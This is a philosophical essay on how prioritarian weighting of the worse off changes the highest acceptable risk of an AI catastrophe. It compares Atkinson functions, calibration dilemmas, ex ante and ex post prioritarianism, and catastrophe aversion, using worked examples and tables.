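The curvature of utility is easy to confuse with the degree of moral priority, because economists often estimate curvature from how people behave when their own money is at stake. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, insist on keeping that estimate separate from the degree of priority, which is an ethical choice. The insurance people buy for themselves is not evidence of how much extra weight a benefit to a poor stranger should get.

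Mixing them up could count the same caution twice. In the simple case from Jones's model, infinite wealth raises everyone's well-being from 6 to 7, and the break-even risk is about 14%. Applying the square root as well lowers it to 7.4%, although nobody in the model is worse off than anybody else. This happens because the prioritarian formula treats a possible future in which people are badly off in the same way as an actual group of badly off people. Someone who thinks priority is only about fairness between people should be suspicious of this extra strictness. The alternative rule, which weights people's expected well-being, would leave the limit at 14%.

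One way to defend the stricter figure is to reject the common assumption that one gamble is better for a person than another if it gives her more expected well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this assumption Bernoulli and notes that some dispute it. From the person's own point of view, a chance of losing some amount of well-being may count for more than an equal chance of gaining it. Suppose this cautious attitude is right, and that social choices should follow expected utility theory, treat people impartially and favour whatever gives everyone better prospects. Then, as Adler and Holtug (2025) point out in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, the resulting ranking of outcomes is prioritarian, and the curve that describes personal caution is also the weighting function. The 7.4% would then match what each person in the model had reason to want. But the argument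 derives priority from how people should view gambles with their own lives, so someone who rejects that kind of caution has no reason to accept it.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all. If we call the square root of someone's level her "real" well-being, the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian sum, and 8.8% becomes the utilitarian limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we must settle how to measure well-being on independent grounds before asking how to distribute it. It makes sense to ask whether a step from 4 to 24 should get more weight than an equally large step from 80 to 100 only after we have settled the measure. The reply works if such grounds exist. Where they are weak, two people who defend limits of 8.8% and 19.2% may partly disagree about how much the better-off group would gain.

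### Where zero lies

If every level in the example were 100 higher, the groups would stand at 180 and 104, and a catastrophe would take everyone to 100. The gains and losses would be the same, so the utilitarian limit would stay at 19.2%. But the prioritarian limit when the better-off group gains would rise from 8.8% to 16.7%. The square root curves much less between 100 and 200 than between 0 and 100, so priority has less effect.

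Temperature scales have a similar feature. Converting from Celsius to Kelvin adds 273 to every reading and doesn't change the differences between them, but 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 only on a scale whose zero means no heat. A utilitarian needs only the differences between well-being levels, but according to Adler and Treich, every prioritarian needs more information than that.

For the most popular family of weighting functions, the extra information is a true zero. Named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, these functions take the form

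f(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where w is a person's level and γ (gamma) sets the degree of priority. When γ is 0 the function is utilitarian, and as γ grows without limit it approaches leximin. The square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5, apart from a constant factor that makes no difference. When γ is 1 the formula breaks down, and the logarithm takes its place. If one person is K times as well off as another, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much. Someone at 80 is 20 times as well off as someone at 4, so a small benefit to the second person counts 4.5 times as much under the square root and 20 times as much under the logarithm.

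The argument for the Atkinson functions is that their verdicts do not depend on the unit of well-being, so multiplying every level by ten leaves every break-even risk unchanged. Adler and Treich point out that two scales differing only in unit give the same comparisons of levels, differences and ratios of well-being, so it is hard to see what further fact could justify choosing a different policy under one of them. But ratios make sense only once the zero is fixed. The Atkinson functions also fail for negative levels, so Adler and Treich suggest putting zero at or below the worst life in any outcome under consideration, for example at the minimum a person needs to stay alive. As someone's level approaches zero, the weight on a small benefit to her grows without limit, which is why they call zero a point of absolute priority.

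A catastrophe that takes people exactly to that point therefore has a dramatic effect on the limit.

| Degree of priority (γ) | Limit if the better-off group gains | Limit if the worse-off group gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.25 | 14.1% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 8.8% | 20.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

Giving the worse off a little priority raises the acceptable risk when the worse-off group gains, but giving them a lot lowers it. Once γ reaches 1, falling to zero wellbeing is infinitely bad, so no benefit to anyone can justify any risk of it. This holds only if the catastrophe reduces wellbeing to zero. If it halved everyone's wellbeing instead, the acceptable risk at γ = 1 (the logarithmic case) would be 56% when the worse-off group gains. Anyone who proposes a prioritarian limit on AI risk therefore has to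 explain how far above zero a life cut short by a catastrophe would be.

The function −e^(−kw), which is outside the Atkinson family, gives the same answer wherever zero lies, but its answer depends on the unit. The constant k sets the degree of priority. With k at 0.01, the limit is 12.1% if the better-off group gains, and adding 100 to every level does not change it. If we record the same lives in units a tenth of the size and keep the same k, the limit drops to about 0.02%.

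### From small cases to large ones

*Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) proves that modest judgements about small cases can commit a prioritarian to extreme ones about large cases. This matters if the degree of priority is a matter of judgement, as Parfit thought, because small, everyday cases seem the safest place to start. The proof adapts a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that someone who maximises expected utility and turns down small gambles must also turn down extremely favourable large ones.

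Let one unit of well-being be a year of very happy life. Ann is half a unit worse off than Bob. We can give Ann that half unit, which makes them equal, or give Bob a full unit. Suppose a prioritarian would help Ann, whatever level they start from. Her weighting function then has to flatten very quickly:

1. If Bob is at 100 and Ann at 99.5, the half unit from 99.5 to 100 must carry more weight than the whole unit from 100 to 101.
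2. If Bob is at 101 and Ann at 100.5, the half unit from 100.5 to 101 must carry more weight than the whole unit from 101 to 102.
3. The function never gets steeper, so the half unit from 100.5 to 101 carries at most half the weight of the whole unit from 100 to 101.
4. The unit from 101 to 102 therefore carries less than half the weight of the unit from 100 to 101. The same reasoning applies at 102, 103 and so on, so the weight more than halves at every step.

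Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, all the units above 100 together carry less than twice the weight of the half unit just below 100, and so less than the weight of the whole unit from 99 to 100. This prioritarian would therefore rather give Ann one more year than give Bob any number of additional years. Because she adds up weighted levels, she would make the same choice between two halves of a population of any size.

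The result also holds for milder judgements than preferring half a unit for Ann to a whole unit for Bob, which some people may think gives Ann too much priority. According to Nebel and Stefánsson, someone who would always rather give Ann 0.9 units than give Bob 1 must prefer raising half the population by 8 units to raising the other half by any amount.

The same arithmetic limits the acceptable risk of a catastrophe. If a prioritarian always prefers giving Ann 0.9 units to giving Bob 1, each unit has less than 90% of the weight of the unit just below it. The unit from 80 to 81 therefore has less than 0.9⁸⁰ times the weight of the unit from 0 to 1, and the same is true of every later pair of units 80 steps apart. Together, all the units a person could gain above 80 have less than 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%, of the total weight of all units above 0. If everyone is at 80 and a catastrophe would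 take them to 0, the break-even risk is at most about 0.02%, even if success brings unlimited well-being.

| Benefit to Ann that always outweighs 1 unit for Bob | Benefit to half the population that outweighs any benefit to the other half | Ceiling on the risk of everyone falling from 80 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 75 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 in 10 billion |

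The first and third rows differ by less than a tenth of a happy year, a difference few people could claim to judge reliably, but it lowers the ceiling from 45% to 0.02%.

A prioritarian might answer that people with excellent lives need no priority, so she would make the small judgement only up to some level. This removes the infinities but still leaves some very large numbers. For example, if she prefers giving Ann 0.75 units to giving Bob 1 at every level up to 100, she must prefer a population with everyone at 75 to one with half at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

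She might also say that nobody has reliable intuitions about 0.9 of a unit. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore restated the problem in percentages for the Atkinson functions, where one judgement at a single level is enough. Suppose someone prefers two people at the same level to one who is 1% better off and one who is 0.5% worse off. She must then also prefer keeping everyone at that level to making half the population 2% worse off, however much better off the other half becomes. Even the milder judgement that a loss of 0.9% outweighs a gain of 1% requires a γ of about 11, compared with 0.5 for the square root. At that value, no gain, however large, would justify more than about a 0.1% risk of halving everyone's well-being.

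### Replies open to prioritarians

A prioritarian can give up the small judgements. Under the square root, 0.9 units for Ann outweigh 1 for Bob only when they are below about level 4.5, so a prioritarian who uses it has already given up these judgements for anyone better off. Nebel and Stefánsson think that giving them up brings prioritarians uncomfortably close to utilitarianism. They argue that if priority were reasonable at all, it would be reasonable to sacrifice a tenth of a unit to help the person who is slightly worse off.

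That seems too quick. A prioritarian judges the strength of Ann's claim by how well her life is going, and a life at 49.1 is going almost exactly as well as a life at 50, so a prioritarian has little reason to treat the two differently. The urge to make Ann and Bob equal may come from caring about equality, which Parfit separated from priority. A function can also be nearly utilitarian about small differences but far from utilitarian about large ones, as the square root is in the two-group example, where it cuts the limit from 19.2% to 8.8%.

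But gentle functions of this kind have a drawback. The square root has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certainty. With this function, raising the better-off group from 80 to about 396 would justify a 50% risk of everyone falling to 0, even if the worse-off group gained nothing. A utilitarian would accept the same risk for a rise to only 164.

Another version of this reply gives priority only to people below some sufficient level. Nebel and Stefánsson illustrate it with a function that follows the square root up to 16 and then continues as a straight line. In the two-group example, the limit is 15.2% if the better-off group gains and 17.6% if the worse-off group does. Both are below the utilitarian 19.2%, because the worse-off group's gain raises it above the sufficient level, where the extra weight stops.

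Alternatively, a prioritarian can accept the extreme conclusions. She might say that the moral value of a single life has a ceiling, even if the person's well-being is infinite. This is less strange for catastrophic risk than for Ann and Bob. Many people would refuse a 50% chance of killing everyone, whatever the prize, and a function with a ceiling can explain why. But Nebel and Stefánsson reply that it is hard to believe such a small loss could outweigh a limitless gain, and that a ceiling does not make this more plausible. The function that sensibly rules out a gamble with everyone's life also rules out making half the population 2% worse off so that the other half can have wonderful lives. They add that someone who is comfortable with such conclusions has little reason to reject leximin as too extreme.

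A more radical response is to stop adding up separately weighted levels. Buchak's relative priority, for example, weights a person's well-being by her rank in the population. That avoids the problem for Ann and Bob, but Nebel and Stefánsson found a worse one for large groups. Take 10,000 people and suppose that, for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, 0.9 units for the lower one outweigh 1 unit for the higher one in at least one case. Then it is better for everyone to be at the same level than for half to be 2 units lower and the other half more than 10²²⁹ units higher. Even if the judgement covers only the worst-off tenth, taking 2 units from each of them outweighs giving everyone else 10⁴³ units each.

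Weighting people by rank also makes those unaffected by a decision relevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the worst-off, middle and best-off person. A change would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while leaving a stranger, Rick, unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the change is an improvement, because the weighted total rises from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, the change makes things worse, because the total falls from 230 to 228. A limit on AI risk set in this way could therefore depend on the well-being of people whom AI would never affect, including people who died long ago.

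The theorem is also a problem for utilitarians, because it applies to dollars as well as to well-being, and many utilitarians explain their dislike of unequal wealth by the declining value of money. Suppose a utilitarian would rather two people have equal wealth than one have $1,000 more and the other $500 less, at every level of wealth up to $100,000. Nebel and Stefánsson show that if only the declining value of money explains this preference, she must also prefer both people having $75,000 to one having $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. Economists who use small choices to set the curvature in a model like Jones's could build in equally extreme caution about large ones.

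Someone who distrusts all such intuitions still has to choose a function. Nebel and Stefánsson suggest that their results can help, since each function's consequences for large cases are now known. For a limit on AI risk, it makes sense to start with large cases, asking, for example, how big a gain to people at 80 could justify a given chance of losing everyone, and then to accept whatever the chosen function implies about Ann and Bob. People will answer differently, and raising γ only from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers the limit in the two-group example from 14.1% to 3.7% when the better-off group gains.

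## Should priority follow people's prospects or how their lives turn out?

A prioritarian judging a gamble can give extra weight to people whose prospects are poor or to people whose lives turn out badly. In a simple case of AI risk where everyone would share the same fate, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 50% on the first view and 29% on the second.

### Two formulas

Let f be the weighting function, such as the square root. Let wᵢₛ be person i's level of well-being in outcome s, and let pₛ be the probability of that outcome. Ex ante prioritarianism weights each person's expected well-being and then adds up the results:

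Ex ante value = Σᵢ f(Σₛ pₛ × wᵢₛ).

Ex post prioritarianism, the form used for the weighted limits so far, applies the weights within each outcome and takes the expectation last:

Ex post value = Σₛ pₛ × Σᵢ f(wᵢₛ).

Suppose everyone has a well-being of 50, and a powerful AI system would give everyone a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. Each person's expected well-being would rise from 50 to 60. If priority to the worse off is represented by the square root of well-being, an ex ante prioritarian takes the square root of each person's expected well-being and accepts the gamble, because √60 ≈ 7.75 is greater than √50 ≈ 7.07. An ex post prioritarian takes the square root of well-being in each outcome before averaging, and refuses because 0.6 × √100 + 0.4 × √0 = 6.0 is less than 7.07, even though the gamble improves everyone's prospects.

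The ex ante prioritarian would go ahead at any risk below 50%, as a utilitarian would. When everyone has the same prospects, any increasing function ranks the options by expected well-being, so how much priority she gives to the worse off makes no difference. The ex post prioritarian would go ahead only if (1 − p) × 10 is more than 7.07, which means the risk p must be below 29.3%.

### Harsanyi's theorem

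In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that critics have since used against prioritarians. In the form that matters here, it shows that a ranking of gambles has to be utilitarian if it meets four conditions:

- A prospect is better for a person if it gives her more expected well-being.
- The social ranking follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the expected social value of its outcomes.
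- If one prospect is better than another for every person, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.
- Everyone counts equally.

The theorem implies that social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Each person's weight is fixed, so it cannot rise when her life goes badly. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal and the sum is utilitarian.

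For any curved weighting function, some gamble, like the AI one, raises expected well-being but lowers expected weighted well-being. If everyone faces that gamble together, a person who values outcomes with the function has to reject it even though it is better for each of them. Only a linear function avoids this problem, but it gives no priority to the worst off.

Harsanyi saw the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, think it more accurately shows a tension between rational social choice, respect for everyone's prospects and equity. An ex ante prioritarian gives up expected utility theory for social choices, and an ex post prioritarian gives up the ex ante Pareto principle. A prioritarian could also reject the first condition, the Bernoulli assumption, and base priority on personal caution instead.

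### Can a choice be right if it worsens everyone's prospects?

Wlodek Rabinowicz defended the ex post form in *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002). He argued that prioritarians should keep expected well-being as the measure of what is good for a person and reject the ex ante Pareto principle. He thought that someone considering only her own interests has no reason to give extra weight to the futures in which she does badly, but someone judging what would be morally better does. On this view, a prospect can be better for each person and still be morally worse.

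This explains how the two judgements can differ, but it won't persuade anyone who finds the Pareto principle obvious. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives a case that makes the principle look much less obvious. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can raise the badly off man to 20 or the well-off man to 91. Helping the badly off man gives each of them an expected level of (20 + 80)/2 = 50, and helping the well-off man gives each of them (10 + 91)/2 = 50.5. The Pareto principle therefore favours helping the well-off man, even though we know this would leave the other man at 10. A prioritarian would help the badly off man if we knew who he was, and Parfit thinks that not knowing makes no moral difference.

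*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) develops a more general argument of this kind. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would preserve one child's sight completely and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight. This riskier medicine gives each child an expected level of 0.825, so it satisfies the Pareto principle. But Teresa cares enough about the worse off to prefer 0.8 for both children to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. Among the Atkinson functions, that preference requires a γ above about 1.3, so the square root would not produce it.

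Teresa might tell each child's guardian that the riskier medicine offered the child the best prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply in four steps:

1. The guardians would approve only because they don't know how the medicine will turn out. A guardian who knew would represent the child's interests better.
2. Fully informed guardians would disagree, since one child would gain from the riskier medicine and the other would lose.
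3. Whichever child would lose, Teresa would side with him and choose the equal medicine.
4. She can work this out in advance. Someone who knows that she would make the same choice whatever the missing information turned out to be should make that choice now.

In 2009, a US government task force recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were going to end up among the worst off.

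The argument from full information does not apply to the gamble in which either everyone rises to 100 or everyone falls to 0. A fully informed person would go ahead if the AI system would succeed and hold back if it would fail, so no single choice is right in both cases. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument implies nothing when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone's fortunes are perfectly correlated. The argument is therefore a reason to reject the Pareto principle for an AI project that is certain to ruin somebody, but not for one whose only danger is a catastrophe that harms everyone equally.

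*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a different problem. The principle is not completely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. Adam can expect 0.825 from the riskier medicine when we describe him by name, but "the child who will do worse" can expect only 0.65. If the principle applies only when prospects improve under every description, it no longer favours that medicine. It still favours the shared AI gamble, because no description picks out a person who does worse than the others.

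### One person with two possible lives

The best-known objection to the ex post form is also strongest in the case of the shared gamble. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, compare choices that affect several people with choices that affect only one. Suppose only Tom is affected, and he is equally likely to end up at 10 or at 80. We can give him either a benefit of 10 if he is badly off or a benefit of 11 if he is well off. If we choose the larger benefit and he turns out to be badly off, we can still justify the choice to him, because it gave him the same chance of a larger gain. We could not say this to him if the larger benefit could only have gone to someone else.

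An ex post prioritarian treats Tom's two possible lives like the lives of two different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that she overlooks how a person's own chance of gaining can compensate him for a risk of losing. In the shared AI gamble, everyone who might lose also has a chance of gaining. Porter replies in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that even if it disregards the unity of an individual's life, this doesn't straightforwardly count against it.

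Parfit answers that Tom's own position is the same whether or not Ted is involved, because Tom has the same chances of the same benefits in both cases. Otsuka agrees that we should help the badly off man when both Tom and Ted are involved, so he must think that Tom's better prospects would not answer Tom's complaint in that case. It is hard to see why they would answer the same complaint when Tom is alone.

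Parfit also thinks we should be more cautious on other people's behalf than they need to be for themselves. Suppose a doctor has an unconscious patient who is equally likely to become severely or slightly disabled. She can give a treatment that would partly cure the severe condition, or one that would completely cure the slight condition and bring a somewhat larger benefit. Parfit thinks she should choose the treatment for the severe condition, but that if the patient were awake and preferred the other one, she should respect that preference. Someone who accepts this could refuse the AI gamble on behalf of people whose wishes she doesn't know and still let them choose it for themselves, though billions of people are unlikely to agree.

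Otsuka and Voorhoeve set aside how Tom compares with other people. If he would be worse off than most people, Otsuka and Voorhoeve might agree that we should help him when he is badly off, because that would reduce inequality. To remove this complication, Parfit imagines a world in which people are always equally well off. Either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be very happy, and the two outcomes are equally likely. We can either reduce the suffering or increase the happiness by a slightly larger amount. Parfit believes we have a stronger reason to reduce the suffering.

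Voorhoeve objected that this judgement may be about suffering, not about being badly off. Parfit replied with the example of a climber who is in great pain on a freezing summit but whose life at that moment is going well, because of the view and her sense of achievement. If relieving her pain seems less urgent than relieving the pain of someone who is badly off, suffering does not fully explain the judgement. This example answers Voorhoeve's objection but adds little for a reader who would have chosen the extra happiness. The world of shared fates is the closest of these cases to human extinction, and the one where the ex post form depends most on a bare intuition.

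In the end, Parfit also gives some weight to prospects. Suppose Jack and Jill will both live to 70. One treatment would give Jack an even chance of living to 90 or only to 60, and would not affect Jill. With another, there would be an even chance that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. Both treatments produce the same pairs of lifespans with the same probabilities, so the ex post formula gives them the same value. But under the second treatment, only Jack risks losing years and only Jill can gain them. Jack's life expectancy is 65, compared with 75 under the first. Parfit agrees that this makes the second treatment harder to justify, and suggests giving more weight to benefits both for people who are badly off and for people whose prospects are poor.

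Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also combine final and expected well-being in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, though they favour an egalitarian way of distributing it. The simplest combination is an average of the two formulas, which Adler, Hammitt and Treich describe as a hybrid approach in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2013). With equal weights, the limit in the shared AI gamble would be about 38%.

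### Tossing the coin again

The case for looking at prospects is strongest when a benefit cannot be divided. Suppose Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless we treat them, and we can save only one of them, who will then live to 80. Many people think we should toss a coin instead of picking Jack. The ex post formula gives √80 + √40 = 15.27 whether we toss a coin or pick Jack. Under the ex ante formula, picking Jack is also worth 15.27, but tossing a coin gives each of them a life expectancy of 60, which is worth 2 × √60 = 15.49 in total.

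However, once Jack wins the toss, their life expectancies are 80 and 40 again, so the ex ante formula recommends another toss, and another after that. Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) recounts this objection and a reply by the economists Epstein and Segal. They let decisions depend on the past and measure expectations only at one relevant time, so a single fair toss is enough.

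The reply works less well when the toss itself makes things worse. Suppose two people are both at 36, and we can toss a coin that will put one of them at 64 and the other at 9. Each person's expected level rises to 36.5, so an ex ante prioritarian prefers the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, the outcome is worse by her own weighting, since √64 + √9 = 11 and √36 + √36 = 12. If she can still undo the result, she will, returning both people to 36. She has then passed up the plan of tossing the coin and accepting the result, which gave both of them better prospects. Alexandrie (2023) points out in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* that the ex ante form violates a version of the Pareto principle that applies to sequences of choices. This is a serious problem, because respect for everyone's prospects was the ex ante form's main advantage.

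She could avoid it by sticking to the plan, but then she would knowingly leave someone at 9 because of a chance that person no longer has. Suppose a government approves an AI system when every region seems equally exposed, then learns that the system would ruin one region. Few people would think that region's equal chance at the start was a good reason to continue.

### McCarthy's doubts and a third formula

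In *The Priority View*, McCarthy questions whether we understand the units in these examples. We could measure differences in well-being by how strongly people prefer one thing to another, or by which gambles are better for them. When researchers measured people's preferences both ways, the results did not match. The same ranking could therefore be utilitarian on one measure and prioritarian on the other, so McCarthy distrusts the intuition that a unit of well-being matters more to someone who is worse off. In the AI gamble, 50 might be halfway between 0 and 100 in strength of preference, but a certain 50 might still be better for each person than a 60% chance of 100. Refusing the gamble would then be in everyone's interests, and a utilitarian who measured well-being by gambles would refuse it too.

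McCarthy instead defines the priority view by its attitude to risk. On this view, when each possible outcome would leave everyone equally well off, society should be more cautious about a gamble than each person's own interests require. A certainty that everyone is at 50 is then better than an even chance that everyone is at 100 or everyone is at 0, even if the two prospects are equally good for each person. Ex ante prioritarians are indifferent between these options, so they don't count as prioritarians on this definition. McCarthy defends the principle of extra caution but concludes that the priority view as a whole fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds.

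Alexandrie replies that Parfit's original lecture was about distribution between people and did not mention risk, so extra caution need not be part of the view. He also shows how a prioritarian can do without it, starting from a case by the philosopher Toby Ord. A coin toss would leave two people both at 4 or both at 100, and the alternative leaves one at 36 and the other at 49 for certain. The toss gives each person an expected level of 52 and guarantees equality. But the ex post prioritarian chooses the certain option, which is more unequal and gives both people worse prospects, because √36 + √49 = 13, while the toss is worth only ½(2 + 2) + ½(10 + 10) = 12.

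Expected utility theory requires society to maximise the expected value of some measure of outcomes, but that measure need not be the sum of square roots. Alexandrie uses the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level that would be exactly as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it. For people at 36 and 49, the average of the square roots is 6.5, so the equivalent is 6.5² = 42.25. The toss is worth 52, so it is better on this measure. This formula ranks outcomes that are certain just as other prioritarians do, but it evaluates the shared AI gamble as a utilitarian would, so the limit on acceptable risk is 50%.

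Fleurbaey and Zuber reach a similar approach by applying the Pareto principle only to gambles that leave everyone equally well off in every outcome. In such gambles, nobody loses so that somebody else can gain. The approach still rules out the coin toss between 64 and 9, whose equivalent is 5.5² = 30.25.

But the formula makes the limit for one person depend on people whom the gamble doesn't affect. If everyone is at 50 and takes the AI gamble together, the limit is 50%. If one person in a population of a million takes it alone, the limit is about 29%. This seems to conflict with the idea that the strength of a person's claim depends only on how her own life goes.

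### When everyone faces the same AI risk

If people start from different levels, the ex ante form no longer agrees with utilitarianism. Suppose one of the two earlier groups, at 80 and 4, gains 20 if the AI system succeeds.

| Who gains | Who falls to 0 | Utilitarian | Ex ante | Ex post | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off group | Everyone | 19.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% | 16.8% |
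| Worse-off group | Everyone | 19.2% | 37.5% | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Better-off group | Worse-off group | 83.3% | 48.2% | 34.5% | 37.8% |

When the worse-off group gains, ex ante priority almost doubles the utilitarian limit, but ex post priority barely changes it. Both give extra weight to the gains of people at 4. Ex post priority also gives extra weight to avoiding the future in which everyone is at 0, which cancels most of the effect. The case for supporting a risky AI project for the sake of the poor is therefore much stronger if priority follows prospects.

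Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism also treat future people differently. In *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, Adler and Treich (2016) imagine a planner who divides a cake of unknown size between a first generation and a later one, which gets the rest. Under standard assumptions, a utilitarian sets aside extra for the later generation because its share is uncertain. An ex ante prioritarian sets aside less extra, because the utilitarian's choice leaves the later generation better off on average than the first. An ex post prioritarian usually sets aside more than the utilitarian, because she gives extra weight to the possibility that the cake is small. For AI, this suggests that ex ante priority can favour people alive now over later generations who face an uncertain future.

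Even a rule that is neutral about shared gambles can recommend more spending on safety than utilitarianism does. Fleurbaey and Zuber find that their approach can justify paying more to prevent a catastrophe if its victims would be worse off than the present generation, but justifies paying less if they would still be better off.

### When some people are nearly certain to lose

Suppose ten people each have a well-being level of 50. An AI project would raise anyone it doesn't harm to 60, but on average one of the ten would fall to 0. Neither of the two main formulas gives results that depend on whether the losses happen together, but the ex ante formula's result does depend on how the risk is divided among the ten.

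| Risk of falling to 0 | Ex ante total | Ex post total |
|---|---|---|
| None (holding back, everyone at 50) | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 10% for each person | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| 91% for one person, 1% for each of the others | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 99% for one person, about 0.1% for each of the others | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| 100% for one person, none for the others | 69.7 | 69.7 |

The ex post prioritarian rejects the project however the risk is distributed. The ex ante prioritarian accepts it when everyone shares the risk and rejects it when one person is certain to be ruined. That seems to favour the ex ante view, but giving that person a 2% chance of escape makes the project acceptable on that view again, because the square root function rises so steeply near zero.

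Adler and colleagues found the same pattern in rules for reducing the risk of death. Under ex ante prioritarianism, lowering a person's risk is worth more the higher her risk already is. If we use the square root and count death as zero, a small increase in the chance of survival is worth three times as much for someone with a 10% chance of surviving as for someone equally wealthy with a 90% chance. Under the ex post formula, it is worth the same for both. An ex ante prioritarian would therefore direct AI safety measures first to the people in greatest danger, such as those in regions that could not contain an engineered pandemic.

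The ex ante formula also gives a developer a reason not to find out who would be harmed. As long as nobody knows which of the ten people will be ruined, each faces a 10% risk and the project passes. A study that identified the victim would make the project fail. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, by contrast, conclude that if Teresa can easily learn which child the riskier medicine would harm, she has to find out, and that she cannot justify her choice to that child by saying that nobody knew.

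## Does priority to the worst off make the death of everyone especially bad?

Giving extra weight to the worse off does not by itself make it worse for everyone to die together than for the same expected number of people to die separately. On one version of prioritarianism, it is better if people share the same fate. Human extinction would also prevent future people from existing, but someone who never exists is not badly off, so how much that loss matters depends on other principles.

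### Dying together or separately

Suppose there are two people. A shared gamble would either kill both or leave both alive, with equal probability. A certain loss would kill exactly one of them. The expected number of deaths is one either way. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the ex post prioritarian sum, which weights people's levels within each outcome, gives a tie:

Shared gamble: ½ × (√1 + √1) + ½ × (√0 + √0) = 1.

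Certain loss: √1 + √0 = 1.

Any other weighting function also gives a tie, because each death removes the same weighted amount no matter who else dies.

The equally distributed equivalent is the level that, if everyone shared it, would be just as good as the actual outcome. It breaks the tie in favor of the shared gamble, because that gamble never leaves one person dead while the other lives. In the shared gamble, everyone is at 1 or everyone is at 0, so the expected equivalent is 0.5. After the certain loss, the average of the square roots is 0.5, so the equivalent is 0.5² = 0.25.

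The same holds for larger populations. The planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. On the equally distributed equivalent, the certain deaths leave a value of 0.9² = 0.81, which makes them as bad as a 19% chance that everyone dies. The gap narrows if people who die early keep the value of the years they have lived. If a full life has a value of 80 and a life cut short has a value of 40, the certain deaths are as bad as an 11.5% chance that everyone dies.

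*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives two travel examples that show why people might disagree about shared fates. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but if they all fly together, nobody will be left to grieve. The American President and Vice President travel separately so that a single crash cannot kill both. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, like the family's crash, but also nobody to carry on, which is the worry about the two leaders. A prioritarian can count bereavement as a loss of well-being for the survivors, but the importance of carrying on has more to do with people who come later.

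The equally distributed equivalent gives more value to saving someone when others are already safe. If we save one of the two people while the other dies, the value rises from 0 to 0.25. If we save one when the other is already safe, it rises from 0.25 to 1, a gain three times as large. In a population of 8 billion, saving the last person when everyone else is safe would be worth about 16 billion times as much as saving a single person from a disaster that killed everyone else. Many people would expect the reverse, since the first few thousand survivors could rebuild humanity. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, concede that it may seem disturbing to favour badly off people whose society is doing well. They reply that a measure like flood protection helps many badly off people at once, which may make up for the lower weight on each. The reply works for measures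 that prevent extinction, because saving both people is worth the full 1.

### Which rules are averse to catastrophe

Adler and colleagues worked out which ways of evaluating policies show catastrophe aversion, the preference for avoiding many deaths at once. In one test case, a population of N people faces N possible states of the world. Under one policy, exactly one person dies in every state, while under another, everyone dies in one state and nobody in the rest. If the states are equally likely, both policies have one expected death. Utilitarianism, ex ante prioritarianism, ex post prioritarianism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis are all indifferent between them.

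A planner who wants to avoid the catastrophe has to add up everyone's well-being in an outcome and then apply another function to the total, one that flattens as the total rises. Losing half of the total is then less than half as bad as losing all of it. The equally distributed equivalent uses a function that gets steeper instead, so it favours shared fates.

The table shows what each rule implies for the two-person case. The last row applies the square root to the total.

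| Rule | Highest chance of both dying that is no worse than one certain death |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 50% |
| Ex post prioritarianism | 50% |
| Ex ante prioritarianism, if a coin picks the victim | 50% |
| Ex ante prioritarianism, if we know the victim | 75% |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 75% |
| Square root of the total | 29% |

The extra step is separate from priority to the worst off, because a utilitarian can apply it to a simple sum of well-being and a prioritarian can leave it out. So people need a reason other than priority to think that extinction is worse than the expected number of deaths implies.

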